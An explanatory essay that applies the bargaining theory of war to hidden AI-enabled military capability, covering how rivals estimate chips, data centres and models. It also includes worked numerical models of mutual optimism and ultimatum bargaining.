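# Bargaining theory of war and private information about AI-enabled military power

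## War as a failed bargain

The bargaining theory of war, from political science, tries to explain why states fight even though war destroys lives, money and equipment on both sides. Most wars end in a settlement while both sides could still fight on. If two governments could foresee that settlement, both would gain by agreeing to it before fighting. Bargaining theorists therefore treat the outbreak of war as a failed negotiation and look for what made it fail. One of their main answers is private information, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not.

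AI-enabled military power is fighting strength that depends on artificial intelligence in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or logistics. Much of it is software, which a rival cannot count in satellite images, and much of it has been used little in combat. So if private information ever causes wars, private information about AI-enabled power should be able to cause them.

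Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe bargaining theory as the discipline's established view and point to its place in widely used textbooks. Lake co-wrote one of those textbooks and admits he was an early convert, so this is an insider's account. In the older view, states went to war for gain, such as territory, markets or status, so analysts looked for the motive. But motives for war are more common than wars. Most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive cannot be the whole explanation.

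### The settlements both sides prefer to war

Suppose two states, A and B, want the same territory, whose total value is set at 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both greater than zero.

A state's war payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its cost of fighting. This is p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. A will refuse any share smaller than p − cA. B will refuse any settlement that leaves it with less than 1 − p − cB, so it will never let A have more than p + cB. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both states, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The range has width cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so it cannot be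 empty as long as war costs something.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, illustrates the point with two people who have $100 to split. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

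Slantchev's course lecture *Rationalist Theories of War* (2014) sets out some less obvious results. A change in p shifts the bargaining range without closing it, so relative power determines what each state gets but does not by itself determine whether they fight. Even a state that is certain to lose keeps some leverage, because beating it would still cost the winner cA, and the winner would give up a little to avoid that cost. At most one state can prefer war to the status quo, and the other would then rather make a concession than fight.

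The symbols also separate capability from resolve, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Capability is whatever changes a state's chance of winning, so it affects p. Resolve is how much cost a state will bear for what is in dispute. It affects cA and cB because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the stakes. A state that cares a great deal about a province has a small c even if it expects heavy casualties, while two states with little to gain from each other have large values of c even if neither expects much damage.

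Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must know that there is some true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure half share, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. And it must be possible to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. He thinks none of these assumptions is very demanding.

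### Fearon's puzzle and his answers

Fearon asks why states fail to agree on a division if a bargaining range always exists, and he argues that most of the familiar explanations of war do not answer this question. For instance, without a world government, nobody prevents a state from using force, but that does not explain why a state would choose an option that leaves both sides poorer than a deal would. Nor is it enough to say that war happens when each side expects to gain more than it loses. In Fearon's example, war is worth $30 to each of two people, but both would do better with a deal that gave them $50 each.

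His own first answer is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. A state that does not know its rival's strength or resolve could ask, but the rival has reasons not to answer honestly. A state that exaggerates its strength or its willingness to fight may get better terms, so its opponent learns to discount what it says. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect. A few days earlier the German secretary of state had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

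States have reasons to hide their strength as well as to exaggerate it. Lake and Wan give the example of a battle plan. A state that revealed a good plan might persuade its opponent to concede, but the opponent could also use the information to defeat the plan. The opponent may also doubt that the plan is real, because it knows that no sensible state would give away a real one.

A commitment problem is a state's inability to promise credibly that it will keep a bargain later, especially when power is shifting. It can cause war even between states that know everything about each other, and it is the main rival to private information as an explanation of war. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, in large part because it could not trust him not to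 use the islands to press for more. Both governments would have preferred a small transfer of territory to war, but no one could have held Stalin to those terms.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided, so no available settlement falls within the bargaining range. He accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, which could not be shared. But states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Fearon thinks that when leaders treat a stake as indivisible, it is usually because of their domestic politics. Lake and Wan are slightly more open to the explanation when people have religious or nationalist attachments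 to a piece of land.

The list covers only wars between states that behave like single rational actors. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, although he believes such cases matter a great deal in practice. He also sets aside irrationality. He argues that one must know what rational states would do before judging how much of the historical record needs another explanation.

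### Blainey and disagreement about strength

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey had offered a simpler answer two decades earlier in *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of some three hundred years of conflict: "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". When both sides agree on which of them is weaker, that side gives way. When they disagree, each holds out for terms that the other thinks it is too weak to demand, and they fight until the war makes clear which is stronger.

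Blainey defined strength broadly. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, he thought leaders weigh seven things: military force and the ability to apply it in the war zone, the likely behaviour of outside powers, unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country, memories of earlier wars, the economy's capacity to sustain the fighting, nationalism and ideology, and the character of the leaders. AI bears most directly on the first, so two governments could agree fully about each other's military AI and still disagree about other factors, such as whether an ally would join the war.

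Blainey was most struck by the optimism of nations going to war. In *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann reviews the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, which covers the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. He quotes the claim that most nations went to war with an "unjustified degree of optimism" and offers Vladimir Putin's expectations in 2022 as a classic case. The pattern is suggestive, but on its own it cannot show that optimism caused the wars, since leaders may have been just as optimistic in the crises they settled.

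Fearon argues that Blainey's explanation is incomplete. Blainey attributes the optimism to national moods with no basis in fact, which makes his theory one of irrational war, although other scholars had usually read it as a theory of rational war. If the two sides instead disagree because each has facts that the other lacks, each should realise that its own estimate is unreliable, and both could gain by pooling what they know. Blainey does not explain why they fail to resolve the disagreement by talking. Fearon points out that scholars of lawsuits had already moved beyond a similar explanation. They first explained costly trials by the litigants' differing expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each litigant privately knew about the strength of its case.

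He also argues that war does not require disagreement about strength. A may know its exact chance of winning but misjudge B's resolve and demand too much.

Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to illustrate hidden capability. Russian leaders, like most European observers, believed that Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved its own army, which had seen relatively little fighting. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar, confident of his strength, had conceded nothing important. Japan had no good way to correct him. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its army was better than it looked,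 and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

A secret or untried military technology might put a state in Japan's position today. But Fearon was less confident about hidden capability as a cause of war than about hidden resolve. If hidden capability often mattered, leaders in a crisis should take an opponent's firmness as a sign of greater strength than they had assumed, and lower their own estimate of victory. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

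### How much disagreement is too much

When the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, the bargaining range narrows but does not always close. (When they add up to less than 1, because each side thinks poorly of its chances, the range widens.) Slantchev works out when the range closes. Suppose A is either strong, and wins a war with probability pH, or weak, and wins with a lower probability pL. Neither side, including A itself, knows for certain which it is. A believes it is strong with probability qA, and B believes A is strong with probability qB.

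By its own reckoning, then, A wins with probability pL + qA(pH − pL), and its war payoff is that figure minus cA. B puts A's chance of winning at pL + qB(pH − pL), so B's own war payoff is 1 − pL − qB(pH − pL) − cB. If the two payoffs add up to more than 1, the whole prize is too small to satisfy both states at once. Adding them and cancelling pL gives the disagreement condition:

(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB

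Mutual optimism, here and in Slantchev's lecture, means beliefs that meet this condition. The first bracket is how far the two sides disagree about whether A is strong, and the second is how much A's strength affects the outcome of the war. No deal exists when the product of the two brackets exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

In a hypothetical case, A has fielded an AI targeting system, which finds targets and assigns weapons to them, but nobody has yet used it in a war. If the system works as intended, A wins with probability 0.8. If it breaks down under combat conditions, A wins with probability 0.4. A has run trials and is 90 percent confident that it works. B has seen none of the trials and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it works. The left side of the condition is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.28.

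Now suppose war costs each side 0.10, a total of 0.20. A puts its chance of victory at 0.76 and will not accept a share below 0.66. B puts A's chance at 0.48 and will not concede more than 0.58, so no deal is possible. If the cost rises to 0.15 each, a total of 0.30, A will accept 0.61 and B will concede up to 0.63, so a narrow range of deals becomes possible again. The table adds two variations on the same case.

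| Case | Left side | Total costs | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deal exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 | No |
| Costlier war | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.63 | Yes |
| B grows more impressed (qB = 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Yes |
| System matters less (pH = 0.6) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.54 | Yes |

In the original case, B gives itself only a 52 percent chance of winning, while A gives itself 76 percent. These estimates add up to 1.28, but the true chances must add up to 1, and the excess of 0.28 is the left side of the condition. Mutual optimism therefore does not require each side to expect victory, although Blainey's wording suggests that it does. Japan in 1904 thought its chances no better than even. If the Russians meant nine in ten by "almost certainly", the two estimates came to 1.4, and war would have had to cost the two empires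 more than 40 percent of the value of the stakes to leave any room for a deal.

The term pH − pL measures how much a new weapon could shift the odds of victory. Since the two governments' beliefs can differ by at most 1, no disagreement can rule out a deal once the total costs of war reach pH − pL, which is 0.40 in the example. Slantchev accordingly mentions an untested technology that might prove decisive as something that can make war more likely. If an AI tool that speeds up the supply of spare parts shifted the odds by only 0.05, two governments could disagree about it completely and a deal would still be possible unless the total costs of war were below 0.05.

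In the model, the condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. With total costs of 0.30, both states would accept any deal between 0.61 and 0.63, but they could easily fail to reach one because the range is narrow, each is unsure of the other's limits, and each wants the end that favors it.

The model also takes these beliefs as given. It does not explain how A came to be 90 percent confident and B only 20, or why B does not reconsider when it sees that A is ready to fight. Whether rational states can hold such beliefs is disputed. Critics call the mutual optimism explanation incoherent, and Slantchev and Tarar defend it in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*.

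## What rivals can and cannot see of AI-enabled military power

AI could change every term of the disagreement condition: the gap in beliefs about A's strength, how much that strength matters, and the costs of war. Some of these changes would make war less likely.

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) considers how AI might improve logistics, intelligence, planning and weapons. If both sides can see that it has made one of them stronger, he argues, the other should concede more. In the model, qA and qB rise together and no gap opens between them. The danger comes when AI makes a state stronger and its rival does not know it.

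The effect on costs could go either way. Machines that replace soldiers reduce a state's own losses, and if they do so for both sides, cA + cB falls and the bargaining range narrows. But AI also helps each side destroy more of what the other has. Lindsay doubts that war will become cheap, since in Ukraine both armies use drones in a long war of attrition. (He adds that a state fighting with robots may look unwilling to suffer losses, which is a matter of resolve.)

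AI also changes what states want. If chips make armies stronger, Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, becomes more valuable. This lowers both c's, because they are measured relative to the stakes, even if the war would kill just as many people. Lindsay concludes that the overall effect of AI on war is indeterminate. That effect then depends largely on qA − qB, and so on what B can find out about A.

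### Hidden, unpredictable or changing fast

Writers on military AI often call it uncertain without saying who is uncertain. If A has learned from trials that its targeting system works, and B has not, A holds private information. If nobody knows how the system will perform in a real war, A has no private information about that. Both states might then put the chance that it works at 50 percent, in which case qA − qB is zero and the disagreement condition fails, even if neither knows much. They could still interpret the same thin evidence differently, but private information would not explain the difference.

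Fast change that shifts power between two states creates a commitment problem, whether or not either state is hiding anything.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, makes part of this distinction. She separates uncertainty about how AI will develop, and how armed forces will best use it, from what she calls opacity. But she uses "opacity" for both engineers' inability to trace why their own models produce a given answer and companies' secrecy about their models and training data. Only the secrecy gives one side knowledge that the other lacks.

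### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI-enabled power to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group measures them, mostly from public sources. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers draw, and use that figure to estimate the number of chips. They check their estimates against building and air-quality permits. The group estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

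The method also works in China, where fewer documents may be available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia that houses AI chips owned by Huawei. Between May and August 2026, the site's estimated capacity rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The evidence was a newly finished building whose cooling-tower fans showed traces of motion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

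Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what a satellite would detect at sites of different sizes.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far more cooling than a building of that size normally has |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or supermarket |
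| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

They put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, so an intelligence agency may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a site at the upper end would be larger than Horinger was in August. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the simplest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where equipment can arrive through normal deliveries.

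Buying the chips leaves a trail, however. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), even classified programmes will probably have bought theirs through traceable channels at some point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could account for much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Smuggling makes the count for China less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total. Beijing may not have an exact count either, and to the extent that it doesn't, the number of smuggled chips is not its private information.

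A rival that correctly counts a country's chips still has to guess how they are used. Epoch AI's analysts often cannot tell who is using a data centre even when they know its size, because companies keep their rental deals secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless suppliers have to check who their customers are.

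### Released and unreleased models

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to AI. The main problem it identifies is that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and other open sources, but have far more trouble finding out which algorithms it runs and what those algorithms can do.

A model's abilities are easier for other governments to judge once a company releases it, because they can then test it. Epoch AI combines test results into an index of general ability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The American and Chinese governments therefore have little reason to disagree about whether the lead exists, though they may disagree about how much it would help in a war.

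The index cannot cover a model that its developer keeps secret. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that companies increasingly hold systems well ahead of anything the public can use, such as an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but was still months from release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, however, argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so their employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before everyone else. It acknowledges that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept a later model, o1, secret for ten months.

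Safety concerns could lengthen the delay further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will delay release, by choice or because the law requires it, if there are signs of trouble. Rivals could not test a model held back for this reason, but such a model would add nothing to a country's fighting strength until its armed forces could use it.

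### From software to fighting strength

American officials talk fairly openly about how widely their forces use AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's figure for the Pentagon's generative AI platform. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems the military used to analyse data. A rival can learn from these reports that adoption is broad. But many of the two million users may have been doing office work such as drafting memos, and the reports don't show whether units with Maven find targets faster than units without it.

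This kind of openness can also end. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office on President Trump's orders and redesigned the office's website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts were urging the renamed office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied.

Americans assessing China face a similar difficulty. Chinese firms market AI tools for military intelligence, and Beijing has spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting private companies whose AI has defence uses. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US officials and experts were divided over whether the tools posed a threat. They also saw the surge of products as a sign that Beijing wanted to project strength in intelligence. A government with that aim has a reason to let its companies exaggerate,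 an example of what Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent.

Training and doctrine are harder still to judge. Lindsay criticises what he calls the input theory of military AI, the assumption that more data, more computing power and better algorithms produce a stronger army. Gunpowder and aircraft helped only states that rebuilt their doctrine and defence industries around them. Some states failed to do so, and some that succeeded still lost their wars. He expects AI to make human judgement more important in war, so a rival could know every chip and model that A owns and still misjudge how well A's officers use them. Only battle shows how well A's forces perform against a capable enemy, so A may not know this beforehand either.

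### The case that AI widens disagreement

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI makes mutual optimism more likely because it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They therefore expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Two governments might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

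The difficulty of counting AI supports their conclusion better than the poor quality of the tests does. The measurement studies they cite are about benchmarks for language models, and a bad benchmark misleads a model's owner as well as the owner's rivals. If A's trials of its targeting system are unreliable, A has no good reason to be 90 percent confident in it. A might be overconfident anyway, but then the disagreement comes from A's mistake and not from private information.

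The example of cyberattacks is closer to true private information. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. The attacker would then know something about the victim's strength that the victim did not.

The attacker could not safely use that knowledge to get a better deal, because the victim would close the hole as soon as it found out. Lindsay thinks the same is true of many planned military uses of AI, which depend on speed, stealth and surprise. If a weapon works only while it is secret, its owner cannot reveal it to back up a threat. Lake and Wan's general with a good battle plan has the same problem, but the plan covers only one campaign. If much of a state's AI-enabled power works this way, a large part of its strength may never enter the negotiations.

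Frequent updates can make even an accurate estimate useless. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to change the models behind its classified work. A rival that had spent a year studying how Anthropic's models fail would have lost much of the benefit within weeks. The models are also improving quickly. Amodei (2026) wrote that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

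Suppose B's spies correctly report in January that A's targeting system works badly, and B puts the chance that it would work in war at 20 percent. In March, A installs a better model, tests it and becomes 90 percent confident. If B doesn't learn of the change, the left side of the condition is back at 0.28, and with total costs of 0.20 no deal is possible. But if B knows that A updates its software every few months, it should put less trust in an old report. If B raises its estimate to 50 percent, the left side falls to 0.16 and a deal becomes possible again. Fast change therefore creates this kind of disagreement only when B misses the updates and doesn't allow for the possibility that it has.

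### Leaks and copies

Secrets about AI are also hard to keep. Delaney thinks a state with spies inside its rival's leading AI project would know a fair amount about that project's capabilities and plans. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to become more confident that a country has no secret AI programme. People who change jobs also take what they know with them, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work.

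But leaks can be hard to interpret. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discusses his company's computing resources and Huawei's hardware in unusual detail. Readers had to judge whether such claims were technically plausible, and a government would also have to consider whether someone had leaked them on purpose.

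Rivals probably learn more from what developers publish than from spying. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. B can therefore learn roughly what A's leading public models could do about four months ago by running a similar open-weight model on its own computers, without relying on A's claims.

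This narrows disagreement about models more than about armies. B would learn, for example, how well such a model reads satellite images, but not how A has connected it to artillery. A crisis can also begin and end in less than four months.

### How much a hidden advantage could win

A state's hidden AI capabilities matter less if they have little effect on who would win a war. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would give its owner a smaller military advantage than many expect.

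He argues in part that even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time, because armies learn to be unpredictable. Germany's plan to defeat France in 1940 succeeded, but if the Allies had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AGI might have picked the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

Enemies adapt to new weapons once they have seen them. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army with AGI would need constant replacements, and its factories' output would limit what it could do. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike against a nuclear-armed state, because one surviving weapon could do intolerable harm. Victory in battle also does not guarantee the political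 result the winner wants. The United States had ample military force in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

In the disagreement condition, countermeasures bring pH closer to pL, and attrition keeps cA + cB high. Both make a deal more likely to remain possible even when two states disagree completely about an AI system.

Others reach similar conclusions about the most extreme scenarios. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites an analysis by Coates, which finds that a country that alone had powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist it. Delaney disagrees, putting the chance of such an advantage above 50 percent if one country develops superintelligence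 alone. A reader who had spent time on the question replied that it was below 10 percent. Neither appears to be relying on secret information, so they seem to disagree about something hard to predict.

Weisiger's argument is strongest for wars between advanced militaries. He expects armies that use AI well to pull further ahead of those that do not, so pH − pL could still be large in an unequal contest. He also acknowledges that military AI could be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. This exception is large because states in the bargaining model act on their beliefs about the odds, even when those beliefs are wrong.

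States can also keep countermeasures secret. Slantchev's condition assumes that both states agree on pH and pL. Suppose both are 90 percent confident that A's targeting system works, but B has secretly built a jammer. A thinks a working system gives it a 0.8 chance of victory, while B thinks it gives A only 0.5. Both put A's chance at 0.4 if the system fails. A then estimates its overall chance at 0.76 and, with war costs of 0.10 each, will not accept less than 0.66. B estimates A's chance at 0.49 and will not concede more than 0.59. They agree on how likely the system is to work, but they cannot make a deal because A does not know about B's jammer.

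## How hidden strength and hidden resolve lead to war

When the disagreement condition holds, the two states' beliefs leave no settlement that both would accept. But states can also go to war when such a settlement exists, because one demands more than the other will give up. In the simplest model of this, an ultimatum, one state proposes a division of the prize and the other either accepts it or fights.

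### One offer to a rival with a secret

State S is about to make an offer to state D, which has built an AI system for its armed forces. D knows whether the system works, but S does not. If it works, D would win a war with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, D would win with probability 0.3. Both sides know that war would cost each of them 0.1. A strong D, whose system works, therefore has a war payoff of 0.5 and accepts any share of 0.5 or more. A weak D has a war payoff of 0.2 and accepts 0.2 or more.

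Only two offers make sense for S. If it offers 0.5, D accepts whether it is strong or weak, and S keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, a weak D accepts and S keeps 0.8, but a strong D refuses and S must fight a war worth only 0.3 to it (a 0.4 chance of winning, minus the cost of 0.1).

Let q be the probability S assigns to D being strong. The low offer is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q to S, or 0.8 − 0.5q. This is more than the safe 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6, so S will gamble on the low offer even if it thinks D is slightly more likely to be strong than weak.

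Only a strong D refuses the low offer, so if S's estimate q is accurate, the chance of war is q whenever S makes that offer. If q is 5 percent, for example, S makes the low offer and war follows one time in twenty. The risk rises with q up to 60 percent, then falls to zero when S switches to an offer that even a strong D would accept.

Now suppose a working system would give D a 0.8 chance of victory. A strong D holds out for 0.7, so the safe offer leaves S with only 0.3. The low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.7q to S, because a war against a strong D is now worth just 0.1. S risks the low offer whenever q is below about 0.71. A more dangerous opponent makes S more willing to risk war because the safe offer now gives 0.7 to a rival that might have settled for 0.2.

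If pH and pL are D's chances of winning with and without a working system, S gambles when

q < (pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cS + cD)

Lower war costs also raise this threshold. If war cost each side 0.05 instead of 0.1, the first threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

War can happen in this model without mutual optimism. With q at 0.4, S believes D has a 0.42 chance of winning and values war at 0.48, while a strong D values it at 0.5. These payoffs add up to 0.98, so both would accept a settlement giving D between 0.50 and 0.52. S still offers 0.2, which carries a 40 percent chance of war, because that offer is worth 0.6 to it on average.

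After a refusal, S knows that D is strong, and S would rather hand over 0.5 than fight for 0.3, but the model does not allow a second offer. Allowing one would not help S, because a weak D that expected a better second offer would turn down the first one too. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) shows that this limit on S holds quite generally when only one side has private information. If two types of D both settle for certain, they must get the same terms, since otherwise the one with the worse deal would copy the other. So however many offers and counteroffers the two sides exchange, weaker types settle on common terms and stronger types fight, just as they would after some ultimatum. S cannot do better by negotiating in a more elaborate way.

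Fey and Kenkel's proof covers negotiations in which neither side acts at random and chance plays no part after D learns its type. It also assumes that bargaining does not change what war is worth. This excludes surprise attacks, and many AI weapons may depend on surprise. They also looked at real crises and found no statistically significant link between ultimatums and escalation to war. They had expected this, because a state that bargains as well as it can will run the same risk of war without an ultimatum.

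### Why D's word does not help

A strong D wants to tell S that its system works. But if S believed the claim and offered 0.5, a weak D would make it too and get 0.5 instead of 0.2. S therefore learns nothing from the claim and makes the offer it would have made anyway. Fearon proves a version of this for a state that is unsure of its rival's costs. Whatever the rival announces, the first state makes the same demand and the overall risk of war stays the same, as long as the first state does not pick its demand at random.

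Talk can matter under other conditions. In Trager's (2010) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. In this model, statements alone can change what states believe about each other's intentions. Trager studies hostility rather than secret weapons, but a weak D might likewise hesitate to boast of a powerful AI system if the boast could provoke an attack. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* finds that communication can also bring peace when states are unsure which policy the other side wants, presumably because a state with unusual wishes has some reason to describe them honestly. D has no such reason when the dispute is simply over how to divide territory, because it wants a larger share whether or not its system works.

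### Hiding the cost of war instead

Suppose instead that both states know D would win with probability 0.6, but S does not know how much D minds fighting. A resolute D has a cost of 0.1 and, like the strong D, accepts no less than 0.5. A reluctant D has a cost of 0.4 and accepts 0.2. S faces the same choice and numbers as before, so it gambles if it thinks D is resolute with probability below 0.6. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, argues more generally that when the state receiving the offer has the secret, the kind of secret makes no difference to the proposer.

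Real states have more than two possible levels of resolve, so S must choose from a range of offers. In Fearon's model, the more a state demands, the more it gains if the rival gives in and the more likely the rival is to fight. Suppose D's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and S's is 0.1. Only an offer of 0.6 is certain to be accepted. S does best by offering 0.5, which D refuses one time in three. S would offer 0.6 only if its own cost were at least 0.3, the highest that D's could be.

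D's strength affects S's own war payoff, but D's cost of war does not. When D hides its cost, war is worth 0.3 to S whether D is resolute or reluctant, whereas when D hides its strength, war is worth 0.3 to S if D is strong and 0.6 if D is weak. Game theorists say states have private values when one state's secret affects only its own war payoff, and interdependent (or common) values when it also affects the other state's.

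Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), give one historical example of hidden resolve and one of hidden strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

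With interdependent values, a state can learn about its own prospects from how its rival behaves. If q is 0.4 and D is hiding its strength, S first expects to win a war with probability 0.58, and should lower that to 0.4 once D refuses the low offer. If D is hiding only its cost, S's chance stays at 0.4 after the refusal. Fearon knew of no clear case of a revision like the drop from 0.58 to 0.4. Either hidden strength seldom drives crises, or leaders overlook what they could learn about it from a refusal.

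The kind of secret also matters when D, the state with the secret, proposes the division. If D is hiding only its cost, S's war payoff is 0.3 whatever that cost is, so D demands 0.7 and S accepts. If D is hiding its strength, S would be willing to concede 0.7 to a strong D but only 0.4 to a weak one, so a weak D would like S to believe it is strong.

Leventoğlu works out an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning. In it, S refuses the high demand often enough that a weak D gains nothing by bluffing. With the numbers used here, S has to refuse 60 percent of the time. A weak D that bluffed would then get 0.7 four times in ten and a war worth 0.2 six times in ten, for an average of 0.4, the same as it would get from an honest demand. A strong D makes the high demand honestly, but S also refuses it 60 percent of the time, and the two sides fight.

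### Whether any negotiation could guarantee peace

Besides issuing ultimatums, governments can trade proposals for months, call in a mediator or submit to arbitration. Results from a model of one procedure often fail in a model of another. Fey and Ramsay therefore ask which results hold for every possible procedure, an approach they call game-free.

The argument relies on a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. If each government privately told an assistant how strong or resolute it was, and the assistant then negotiated exactly as a government of that type would have done, lying to the assistant would be pointless. A lie would only make the assistant copy some other type's strategy, which the government could have copied itself. So any outcome that states can reach by negotiating, they can also reach through honest reports of this kind. This means that if no scheme of honest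 reports can rule out war, no negotiation can rule it out either.

Fey and Ramsay add that agreements must be voluntary. Either state can reject a settlement and fight, even after seeing the final terms and drawing conclusions from them. They also assume that the two states start from the same probabilities, that one state's type gives no information about the other's, and that every crisis ends in either war or a settlement that wastes nothing. In separate work on mutual optimism, they study what happens if war needs both sides' consent.

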